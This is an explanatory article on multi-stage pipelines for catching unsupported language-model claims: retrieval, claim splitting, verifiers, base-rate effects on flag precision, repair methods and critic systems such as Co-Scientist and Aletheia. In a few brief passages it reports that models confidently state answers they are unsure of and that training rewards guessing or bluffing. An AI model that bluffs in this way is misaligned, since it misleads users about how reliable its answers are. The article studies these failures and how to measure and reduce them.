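# Layered pipelines for checking language-model claims: generation, retrieval, critique and output constraints

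## The four stages and how a checker is scored

A layered pipeline for checking language-model claims is software that passes every answer from a language model through several components before it reaches the reader, to catch statements that have no basis. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by continuing the text it receives. It writes just as fluently when it has no basis for a statement, so a reader usually cannot tell which statements are baseless. Designs vary, but most combine four stages: a model writes an answer, a search component fetches evidence, a second model looks for faults, and ordinary software enforces fixed rules before release.

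### Why language models make unsupported claims

The problem is usually called hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, in which a model fits its probabilities to a large body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can't infer a date it hasn't met. The paper proves a lower bound on how often a model writes errors. Suppose one uses the model's own probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The rate at which the model writes errors is then at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes. For arbitrary facts, the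 bound implies that a model whose probabilities match its training text should err on at least the share of such facts that the text mentions exactly once. Following an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that share is an estimate of how much the text left out. If a fifth of the birthday facts occur exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

None of this requires mistakes in the training text or makes error unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. They give the example of a program that answers from a fixed table and a calculator, prints "I don't know" otherwise, and so never hallucinates. The 2024 proof of the stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, as summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), counts any mismatch between a computable model and a computable truth as a hallucination.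 Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether "I don't know" counts as a mismatch.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because of how they are graded. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% confident.

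Recent models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also wrote that it found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5, released in July, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than the previous model on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Flagging selects for hard cases, so the result shows the direction of change but not how often an ordinary user encounters an error.

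*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes hallucination as text that a model produces from learned habit alone but presents as though it came from evidence in front of it. Writing from habit and writing from evidence are both useful. According to this description, a pipeline doesn't have to stop the model from guessing if a later stage can separate the guesses from the rest.

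### What each stage receives and passes on

The generator is the model that receives the question, often with documents attached, and writes the first draft of the answer. Retrieval takes a query and returns relevant passages. It can run before the generator, to provide source material for the draft, or afterwards, to provide passages for a checker to compare with the draft. Many systems do both.

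The checking stage uses either a critic or a verifier. A critic receives the draft, with or without retrieved passages, and describes its faults, which a person or program must then act on. A verifier returns only a verdict, such as accept or reject. Because a long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, many pipelines first split it into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that a verifier can judge one at a time.

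The final stage is the constraint check, a fixed rule that software applies without any model's judgement. It either passes or blocks the text or data about to go out. The rule may require a date in every record, or forbid any figure that is not in the source. A related technique, constrained decoding, enforces a format while the model is still writing, by blocking every token that would break it.

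Real systems combine these parts in different ways. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, built one for proposing scientific hypotheses. One model generates speculative proposals at a high randomness setting, a second critiques them using web search, and a smaller third model filters the criticism before passing it back. After eight rounds, an evaluator outputs the surviving hypotheses in JSON, a standard text format for data. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start with finished answers. Their verifier compares each atomic claim with the source document, a repair step edits the claims that fail, and a gate rejects any edit that adds a number, date or name missing from the source.

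### True, supported and well-formed

A claim can be true, supported by a given source, or in the right format, and it can have any of these properties without the others. Much confusion about what pipelines achieve comes from measuring one property and reporting another.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model described a neighbourhood from a written brief of map data. The model claimed there were over 90 restaurants, which was false and contradicted the brief's count of 79. It also claimed there were three metro stations, which the brief didn't mention. It named the neighbourhood correctly, but the name wasn't in the brief either, so that claim was true but unsupported. A checker that looks only at the brief should reject both the name and the metro stations, and whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the checker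 was asked to do.

A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false, since the source may be wrong or may be the wrong one to use. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures support against the documents a system cites, and notes that a crude system can score well this way while citing the wrong documents. *Orbit AI* (2026) notes that an answer may be consistent with its evidence and still fail, for instance by reporting that evidence is missing when the question was answerable.

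A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that cited SimpleQA, a well-known set of test questions, for covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but it requires that reference answers not change over time. Matching on surface details is also unreliable. In an example from *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a statement says that an account exceeded its limit, but the evidence may contain the same account and figures and show a balance below the limit.

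Format is the easiest of the three to test and the least informative. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to fill in data records according to a schema, a template that lists the fields and the type of each. One record that would pass every validator gave a person's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". GPT-5.4 met the schema in 99.3% of cases and got 79.8% of the values right. Strict marking explains some of that gap, since "United States" scores zero where the key has "American", but it can't explain all of it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) recommends separately counting outputs that are valid but wrong, because parsers and validators don't catch them.

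A constraint check can test an output's form, and a verifier with retrieved passages can test whether they support a claim. Outside areas such as mathematics and code, where a machine can run the check, a pipeline can test truth only by comparing claims with a source, which may itself be wrong. The term "hallucination" blurs the distinction between truth and support. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, while Fan and colleagues use it for claims without grounding, so two hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

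### Scoring a checker

Suppose a draft report contains 1,000 atomic claims, of which 100 are wrong. A checker rejects 80 of the wrong claims and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Its detection rate, the share of wrong claims that it rejects, is 80%. Its false-rejection rate, the share of correct claims that it rejects, is 10%. Its flag precision, the share of rejected claims that are wrong, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. It releases the other 830 claims, of which 20, or 2.4%, are wrong.

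Now give the same checker a better draft, in which only 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong.

| | 100 wrong claims in 1,000 | 20 wrong claims in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected (80%) | 80 | 16 |
| Right claims rejected (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| Flags raised | 170 | 114 |
| Flag precision | 47% | 14% |
| Claims released | 830 | 886 |
| Wrong claims released | 20 (2.4%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The checker is no worse than before, yet six flags in seven are now false alarms. With *p* for the share of claims that are wrong, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate,

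flag precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, there are so many right claims that, even with a low *f*, the checker flags more of them than there are wrong claims. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, show how much the base rate matters for tools that check whether the references in a scientific paper are genuine. More than half of the references in their main test set are faulty, and roughly nine in ten of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags there are correct. At a 2% rate of faulty references, which they consider realistic for a conference, its precision drops to about 16%, still the highest of the thirteen independent tools they compared. GPT-5.1 detects 84% of the faulty references, compared with Gemini's 48%, but it also rejects 41% of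 the valid ones, compared with Gemini's 5%, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct at the 2% rate. As faulty references become rarer, people have to check many more flags to find each one, but the ranking of tools by precision hardly changes because it depends on the ratio of *d* to *f*.

A checker with low precision can still be useful. The released text is cleaner in the table's second column than in the first. False alarms, however, take up a reviewer's time or, if there is no reviewer, remove true statements from the text.

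Real checkers can perform worse than the invented one. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their claim verifier with human annotations on 6,921 claims, 17% of them unsupported. The verifier's detection rate was 86%, its false-rejection rate works out at 27%, and its flag precision was 40%. The claims came from answers that an earlier detector had marked as suspect. Unsupported claims are presumably rarer in unfiltered answers, so the same detection and false-rejection rates would give lower precision there.

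Some verifiers can also answer "uncertain". If a study drops those cases before computing the rates, a verifier can look better by answering "uncertain" on hard items. Kim and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of items on which the verifier reaches a decision.

### After a rejection

A flag has no effect until the pipeline acts on it. The pipeline can withhold, which means deleting the claim or not releasing the answer. In the first column of the table, withholding removes 80 wrong claims but also 90 right ones.

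Instead of deleting a flagged claim, a pipeline can repair it by substituting a sentence from the source or having a model rewrite it. Retrieve-and-revise systems such as RARR look up evidence for a finished draft and edit the draft to agree with it. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion with both kinds of repair on 916 flagged answers. One claim said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the possible 15-year sentence. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the rewrite kept the supported part. Across all 916 answers, deletion kept 64% of the text and the rewriting procedure kept 80%.

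Rewriting also left more unsupported content than deletion did. According to one judge model, deletion cut the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting cut it by 28; according to another, the cuts were 4 and 1.5 points. Deletion came out ahead under both judges, but the sizes of the cuts differed widely, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures. Repair can also damage answers. In one case, substitution replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 sound answers that the detector had flagged by mistake.

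The remaining option is to send the question back to the generator for a new draft. If each draft is independent and has the same chance of error, repeated tries eventually yield 1,000 accepted answers in the example, of which 2.4% are wrong, the same share as before. But suppose the generator gets a particular question wrong every time, and the checker has an independent one-in-five chance of missing each wrong draft. The probability that a wrong answer gets through within five attempts is then 67%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, make the general point that more sampling reduces the variation between drafts but may leave an error they share in place. A pipeline that retries therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and withhold the answer when it reaches that limit.

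### Four views of what does the work

Some researchers attribute the pipeline's gains to the separate critic, because a model used only to find faults will detect errors that the generator missed. Others attribute them to outside evidence, because a critic given only the draft has little information that the generator lacked. Advocates of fixed rules and formal proof prefer checks that software can run identically every time, without a model's judgment. Others would focus on training the model itself to reason, check its own steps and indicate when it lacks an answer, so that fewer errors reach the later stages.

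## One answer followed through a complete pipeline

Mulakkayala and colleagues recorded what their pipeline did to every claim, so readers can follow one answer from draft to release and count how many others took the same path. The answer followed here is a short news summary about a woman who could go to prison. One sentence gives a date for her arrest that the source article doesn't support.

### The answers and the human marking

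Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, the benchmark that supplied the answers. They gave six language models from 2023 three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from three web passages, summarising news articles, and describing restaurants and bars from a structured Yelp record and a few reviews. Two people then compared each answer with its source and marked any words that the source contradicted or didn't support.

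The two annotators marked any statement the source didn't support, even if it was probably true. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer had any fault, and 78.8% on which words were faulty. They found at least one fault in 29% of the answers to questions and 69% of the Yelp descriptions.

Mulakkayala and colleagues ran their pipeline on the benchmark's test portion of 2,700 answers, 943 of which (35%) are marked as containing a fault. The pipeline's components are all open models now well behind the best, so its results don't show what current checkers can do.

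### Flagging whole answers

The pipeline starts with a detector, a verifier that judges an answer as a whole. The researchers built it by further training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on other answers from the benchmark. It flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers, including the news summary. Annotators had marked faults in 740 of those, so the detector's flag precision was 80.8%. Its detection rate was 78.5%, and its false-rejection rate works out at 10%.

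The other 203 faulty answers went through unchanged, because the later stages receive only the answers the detector flags. Even if those stages repaired every flagged answer perfectly, 7.5% of all 2,700 answers would still contain marked faults. The detector was also slightly better than its training would typically produce, because the researchers trained it five times from different random starting points and used the best of the four runs that gave usable output.

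### Splitting an answer into claims

A splitter then cut the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, between eight and nine per answer. This splitter follows fixed rules, but many systems use a language model. In *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software cuts the answer into sentences, and a model lists the separate claims in each one. The model must replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. It must also keep each negation, quantity, date and "might", since dropping one can change whether the source supports the claim. The model doesn't see the source, because that could influence how it words the claims.

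*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out five criteria for splitting text into claims: each claim should be verifiable, coherent and clear, and the set should be complete and free of repeats. In the paper's example, a single sentence about a subscription service becomes five claims. One claim, that the free trial lasts 14 days, is confirmed by the source, but another, that the trial includes priority email support, does not appear there.

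Splitting helps most with locating faults. Yu and colleagues compared their full method with a single prompt that asked the same model to mark faults directly in the unsplit answer. The full method detected 72% of faulty answers and the single prompt 63%, with similar precision. The gap was much larger for locating the faulty words, where F1 (a score that is high only when precision and detection rate are both high) was 40% for the full method and 8% for the single prompt. A pipeline that only blocks bad answers might therefore work without splitting, but one that edits them has to locate the words to change.

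Models seem to split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had split out. One misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. A similar check in *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, and in three passages the model hadn't split the text far enough.

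Splitting too coarsely matters more when the next step is deletion. The rule-based splitter left two claims in the news summary together: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." If it had separated them, deletion could have removed the arrest and kept the prison term without a rewrite. So some of rewriting's advantage over deletion in this experiment probably comes from coarse splitting.

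Finer splitting isn't always better, though. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which the best claim size depended on the verifier. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improves verdicts when each piece comes with its own evidence, but can worsen them when the evidence is coarse and the verdicts on the pieces are unreliable.

### Scoring each claim against the source

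Retrieval in this pipeline searches only the source document that came with the answer. It uses TF-IDF, an old method that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The verifier, an open model called Qwen-2.5-32B, then reads the claim alongside the whole source and judges whether the source supports it. The pipeline takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" and computes

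support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

A claim passes at 0.50 or above. The arrest claim scored 0.00.

Because the verifier reads the whole source, the word-matching seems to matter mainly for repair, where it can supply replacement text. Reading the whole source makes sense because support for a claim may be spread across a document. In Yu and colleagues' subscription example, one claim is that verified new users can get a seven-day extension of the trial. Confirming it takes three separate sentences, so a checker given only the best-matching one would reject a supported claim.

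The verifier failed 3,014 of the 7,926 claims, or 38%. Among the 6,921 claims that the researchers could align with the annotators' marks, it flagged 2,584. Of these, 1,035 overlapped words that an annotator had marked and 1,549 didn't, so its flag precision was 40%. Its detection rate was 86%.

Moving the pass mark doesn't help much. At 0.10, precision rises to 46% but the detection rate falls to 79%. At 0.90, the detection rate is 91% but precision is 33%. The verifier ranks claims well. Given a random unsupported claim and a random supported one, it scores the unsupported one lower about 88% of the time. Its precision is low because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by almost five to one here.

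The same pass mark also affects tasks differently. Half of the claims in answers to questions failed, compared with a third of those in news summaries. The median support score was 0.56 for the answers and 0.97 for the summaries. Many claims in the answers therefore score close to the pass mark, where a small change in score would reverse the verdict.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

The researchers repaired each flagged answer in three ways. Deletion drops every failing claim. Replacement swaps the claim for the fragment of the source that shares the most words with it. Rewriting uses a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reword the claim so that the source supports it. If the rewrite fails inspection, the pipeline tries replacement, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

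The inspection is a gate that combines the constraint check on new numbers, dates and names with a second scoring by the verifier.

Deletion removes the arrest claim, replacement swaps in the source's words, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting gives "She could face 15 years in prison."

The constraint check would probably not have caught the original error. A GantNews report closely matches the case and appears to be the source article or a copy of it. In that report, the woman bought a plane ticket to Barcelona on March 26, and it is unclear when or where she was arrested. If this is the right article, the date appears in the source, so a rule against new dates would let the false sentence through. Catching the error requires comparing the sentence's meaning with the article's. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Philadelphia Woman Indicted On Charges She Tried To Assist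 And Join ISIL*, which appears to concern the same case, dates the arrest to April 3, 2015, so the claim would be false as well as unsupported.

The gate also inspects only repaired text. If a draft contains an invented date and the verifier passes the claim, the rule never applies to it. The gate is meant to stop the repair step from adding new errors, and it rejected 773 of the 1,686 rewrites that the smaller model proposed. That count includes rejections by both the rule and the verifier, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

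| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Failing claims replaced by source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Failing claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Share of all claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Share of text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

The names of the methods are a little misleading, because even under rewriting the pipeline deleted more than half of the failing claims. The comparison is between deleting all, three quarters and just over half of them.

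The menu error came from replacement. A restaurant description contained the claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements", which scored 0.01. Part of the claim was apparently supported, because a rewrite that kept only "classy and casual" passed the gate. Replacement instead substituted a sentence saying the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". This sentence passed because it came from the source, so it was supported and added no new names or numbers. The gate doesn't test whether a replacement is about the same thing as the original claim. The study's measures of retained text also count the menu sentence as retained.

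Standard measures of factual accuracy have the same gap. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that these measures credit any claim that evidence supports, even one irrelevant to the question. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. They also found irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by a model trained with rewards for supported claims.

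Deletion can also damage an answer by removing something the reader needs. One set of computer instructions told the reader to scroll to the "Default browser" section, which the source called "Web browser". Rewriting corrected the name, while deletion removed the whole step, leaving the instructions incomplete but improving the answer's score for support.

### Edits to answers that annotators marked clean

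The pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that annotators had marked clean, compared with 98.1% of the faulty ones. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. Across all 176 clean answers, deletion kept 75% of the text and rewriting kept 90%.

This may be less damaging than it looks, because the annotators missed many faults. Yu and colleagues re-annotated the benchmark's test portion and found faults in each of 676 answers that previously had no marks. On a subset of 408 answers, an earlier re-annotation had raised the number of marked stretches from 86 to 865. One of the missed faults, a small one, seems to come from another model's summary of the same article about the arrested woman. The summary called Turkey a "common route" to Syria, but the article said only that it was the easiest place from which to enter.

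Some of the 176 answers were therefore probably not clean, and a flag precision of 40% probably understates how well the verifier did. It is hard to tell by how much. Yu and colleagues reviewed only answers where a language model's output conflicted with the original marks, so their corrections depend partly on which errors the model detected.

There is also evidence that the verifier flags too much. *LEMON* (2026) used the same Qwen model to label unsupported text in answers to its benchmark tasks, and researchers then checked a sample by hand. Most of the model's errors were false alarms, especially on answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, and it rarely missed a clear fault. I would guess that both explanations hold, but these studies don't show how many of the 1,549 disputed flags each one accounts for.

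### What three judge models made of the repairs

Mulakkayala and colleagues measured the remaining errors by giving every version of every answer to three judge models: Qwen-2.5-32B again, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B. Each judge marked the words it found unsupported, and an answer with even one mark counted as faulty. The table gives the share of the 916 answers that counted as faulty.

| Judge | Unrepaired | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
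|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, although the gap between replacement and rewriting under Llama could be due to chance. Their results differ in nearly every other respect. Gemma flags a problem in almost every answer, so its results can barely show improvement. Of the unrepaired answers that annotators had marked clean, Qwen wrongly rejected 74%, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

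The researchers also computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges and was at most 0.32 between the judges and the human annotators.

Qwen's figures have a further problem because Qwen was also the verifier. Deletion removes exactly the claims that Qwen scored as unsupported, so Qwen should find fewer unsupported claims in what is left. Llama's figures started at nearly the same level but fell by 26 points, compared with 39 for Qwen's. Using Qwen as the verifier may explain some of this difference, though the two models also differ in other ways.

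Even the shared ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to fail when one mark makes the whole answer faulty. Suppose a judge marks one claim in ten at random. It would fail about 60% of answers at their original average length of 8.7 claims, but about 43% at the 5.4 claims left after deletion, even if no real fault had been removed. The judges' ranking also exactly matches the order of the methods by how much text they keep. The experiment didn't include a version that deleted the same number of claims at random, which would have shown how much of the effect is due to length.

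The human marks give a better estimate for deletion. Of the claims that the researchers could match to the marks, 17% were unsupported before deletion, and 4% of those that remained were unsupported afterwards. So deletion removes real faults, but it also removes 27% of the claims that annotators had left unmarked. The 171 unsupported claims that remained can affect at most 171 answers, or 19% of the total, not counting claims that the researchers couldn't match. Qwen, the judge that flagged the fewest answers after deletion, still flagged 54% as faulty. Rewriting can't be checked this way because nobody has annotated the new sentences.

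### Whether the repaired answers are useful

Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or readable. They also point out that a pipeline can improve its score on a measure of unsupported content by deleting more. An empty answer would get a perfect score. Measuring the share of text kept only partly offsets this, because it counts the many characters in the sentence about the menu whether or not that sentence is useful.

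*RARR* (2022), an older study, came closer to measuring what a reader loses. It scored edits on whether they preserved the original text's intent, as well as on whether sources supported the result. Its editor preserved the intent more than 90% of the time, while two alternatives did so 6% to 40% of the time. A test like that should catch the menu substitution, but it wouldn't show whether someone could follow the browser instructions after the edit.

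Cost is one reason researchers rely on judge models. Human verification for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) cost about $7.50 per claim, with annotators finding the evidence themselves. At that price, checking the 7,926 claims here would cost about $59,000, although checking them against a document already in hand should be cheaper. Yu and colleagues' automatic checker costs about one cent per answer.

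Testing usefulness doesn't require a verdict on every claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues propose that several people rate the four versions of each answer for support, completeness, helpfulness and fluency, without knowing which method produced each version. A few hundred answers might be enough. The best method may well differ by task, since a reader of the news summary can probably do without the sentence about the arrest, but someone following the browser instructions needs the missing step.

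## The case for a separate critic

The verifier in that pipeline could only pass or fail a claim against a document it already had. People who build generator-and-critic systems want a critic that works more like a peer reviewer, reading a whole argument, describing what is wrong with it and sending it back. They argue that finding a fault often takes less work than producing a correct answer, and that a model judges a draft better in a fresh context. They also argue that a generator can take more risks if a later stage removes the failures.

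### When checking is easier than solving

Factoring 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 22 failed attempts before reaching 83, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With trial division, the gap between finding and checking grows quickly as the numbers get longer. The check is also conclusive regardless of how the factors were found, so a generator that merely guesses can't get a wrong answer past the checker.

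Suppose a writer reports that three clinical trials have tested a drug, and lists them. A checker can look up each trial. But to confirm that there is no fourth, the checker has to search the literature as thoroughly as the writer should have, and even a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that none exists. Checking a broad claim for omissions can therefore take as much work as writing it properly. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, gives an idea of the work involved. Before anyone could mark a report on a task, a specialist typically spent 45 to 60 minutes, with a model's help, listing what a good answer should contain, and a second specialist then reviewed the list. A critic that receives only the report has to judge what is missing without such a list.

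Most of what language models write falls between these cases. A mathematical proof is closer to the factors because a reader can check it step by step, although a long proof has many places for a subtle error. A scientific hypothesis is closer to the list of trials because part of its value is that nobody has proposed it before.

### Reading a draft without the working

A critic can be the same model as the generator. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that a model can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing if it is given well-chosen prompts and the final answer without the intermediate reasoning. They suggest two possible explanations. One is that training rewards models for guessing or bluffing, much as Kalai and colleagues argue. The other is that a long chain of reasoning towards a wrong conclusion acts as misleading context, leading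 the model to assign that conclusion too high a probability.

Feng and colleagues don't decide between the two, but the difference matters to anyone designing a critic. If the reasoning is the problem, withholding it should be enough. If training is the problem, the improvement presumably comes from changing the task from answering to fault-finding. (Developers also use critics during training to reward better answers, which is a separate use from checking answers before release.)

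### Letting the generator take risks

Suppose a generator proposes 100 bold hypotheses, of which five are good. A laboratory that tested them all would run 20 experiments for each success. A critic with the rates from the earlier example would reject 80% of the bad hypotheses and 10% of the good ones. On average, 19 bad and 4.5 good hypotheses would survive, so the laboratory would run about five experiments for each success. Without the critic, the only way to get a similar ratio would be to make the generator more cautious, and it might then never propose the good hypotheses.

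This is why Rodríguez Álvarez chose to run a generator at high randomness and leave the filtering to later stages. The reasoning depends heavily on the critic's error rates. A critic that rejected good and bad ideas equally often would discard good ideas without reducing the number of experiments needed per success.

### How Co-Scientist reviews a hypothesis

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for proposing hypotheses, which has an unusually elaborate critic. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and the system divides the work among several components. They all run Gemini 2.0, an older Google model, but each has different instructions.

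The generator searches the web for relevant papers, summarises them and bases hypotheses on the summary. It also writes simulated debates between experts and looks for chains of testable assumptions that, if true, would lead to a discovery. The critic first reviews each hypothesis without searching the literature, to discard obviously flawed or familiar ideas using little computation. Hypotheses that pass get a full review, in which the critic searches for related articles, examines the reasoning and identifies which parts are already known.

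In another review, the critic splits the hypothesis into its assumptions, splits those into smaller ones, and judges each in isolation. This resembles splitting an answer into atomic claims, except that the critic also decides whether a false assumption is fatal or could be repaired in a later revision. In another, the critic walks through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for where it would fail.

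A tournament then ranks the hypotheses. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the winner of a match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. For the leading hypotheses, a model writes out a debate of several turns before it names a winner. Weaker hypotheses get a single quick comparison.

The system next revises the top-ranked hypotheses. It may combine several, simplify one to make it easier to test, search the literature to fill a gap, or deliberately explore ideas unlike those that have done well so far. Each revision enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and leaves the original in place, so a bad edit can't overwrite a good idea. A final component collects recurring faults from the reviews and adds them to the other components' instructions. In the paper's example, nine in ten reviews include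 the concern that a proposed drug for a nerve disease may not be able to enter the brain. After this feedback, all later reviews include a check for this problem.

### What the laboratories found

The largest set of experiments concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists received 30 top-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs and chose five to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. These drugs had some earlier evidence to support them, and one, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients.

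The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. Experts again chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited several leukaemia cell lines. It halved growth in the most sensitive line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in a non-leukaemic control line. Halving growth in two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less toxic to them than to the control cells.

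In a second project, on liver scarring, experts picked three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. The third project tested the system against a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. The group had found that certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by using the tails of different viruses. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, which took two days to produce, matched this discovery.

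The laboratory results show that the whole system can propose ideas worth testing, but they are much weaker evidence that its critic helps, because the researchers tested only hypotheses that had survived the reviews, the tournament and a selection by human experts. Nobody tested a sample of the hypotheses the critic rejected. If those would have succeeded just as often, the reviews contributed nothing.

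### Taking Co-Scientist apart

Gottweis and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. In one, the critic rated the novelty of 200 research ideas from recent biology papers, which it should have scored low because they were already in print. Its average score was 6.14 out of 10 without literature search and 2.38 with it. The critic could judge whether an idea had been proposed before only by searching, so the improvement shows the value of the search tool at least as much as the value of the critic.

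Judging correctness was harder. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Gottweis and colleagues measured how often the critic scored a right answer above a wrong one. It did so 64.3% of the time without search and 65.1% with search, compared with 50% expected by chance. A critic with the error rates in the worked example would do so at least 85% of the time, so this critic could save far fewer experiments on such questions than the one in the example.

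Feeding back the recurring faults helped slightly on GPQA, where a newer Gemini model went from 62.9% to 63.4%. It helped more on the research ideas from published papers, where the critic went from 52.1%, close to chance, to 59.7%. Revision raised the accuracy of the top-ranked answer from 70.9% to 75.4% across 134 GPQA questions. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11, so revision may have had no effect. None of the ablations removes reviewing altogether or gives the generator the same computation to write more drafts.

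The other main evidence is that Elo ratings, averaged across 203 research goals, rose as the system kept working. But the system assigns those ratings itself and passes lessons from earlier debates back to the generator, so later hypotheses should get higher ratings from the same judge even if the science is no better. The ratings do carry some information, since higher-rated answers on GPQA were more often correct.

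A blinded comparison by human experts avoids the circularity, but it is small. The experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with about 2.5 expected from random ranking. Two single models of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were also competitive on Elo while using far less computation. Overall, the evidence for Co-Scientist's critic is weaker than the evidence for the system as a whole.

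### Aletheia and the option to admit failure

DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same idea to mathematics, where a critic has an easier job. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and a verifier returns one of three verdicts. A diagram in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows what follows each verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the system releases the proof. If it is "minor fixes needed", a reviser edits the proof and returns it to the verifier. If it is "critically flawed", the generator starts again. The cycle repeats until a proof passes or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts, in which case it can report that it has failed.

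Feng and colleagues tested Aletheia on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems similar in style and difficulty to those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the proofs. Aletheia scored 95.1% overall. It returned a proof for 29 of the 30 problems, and scored 98.3% on those. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* (2026), lists a lower score of 91.9%, a difference of about one problem.

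The value of letting the system admit failure is clearer in a second, internal benchmark of PhD-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of those answers were right, so a mathematician would have fewer than about 11 wrong answers to read through for every 100 exercises. Feng and colleagues write that the option to admit failure made their collaborations with the system more efficient.

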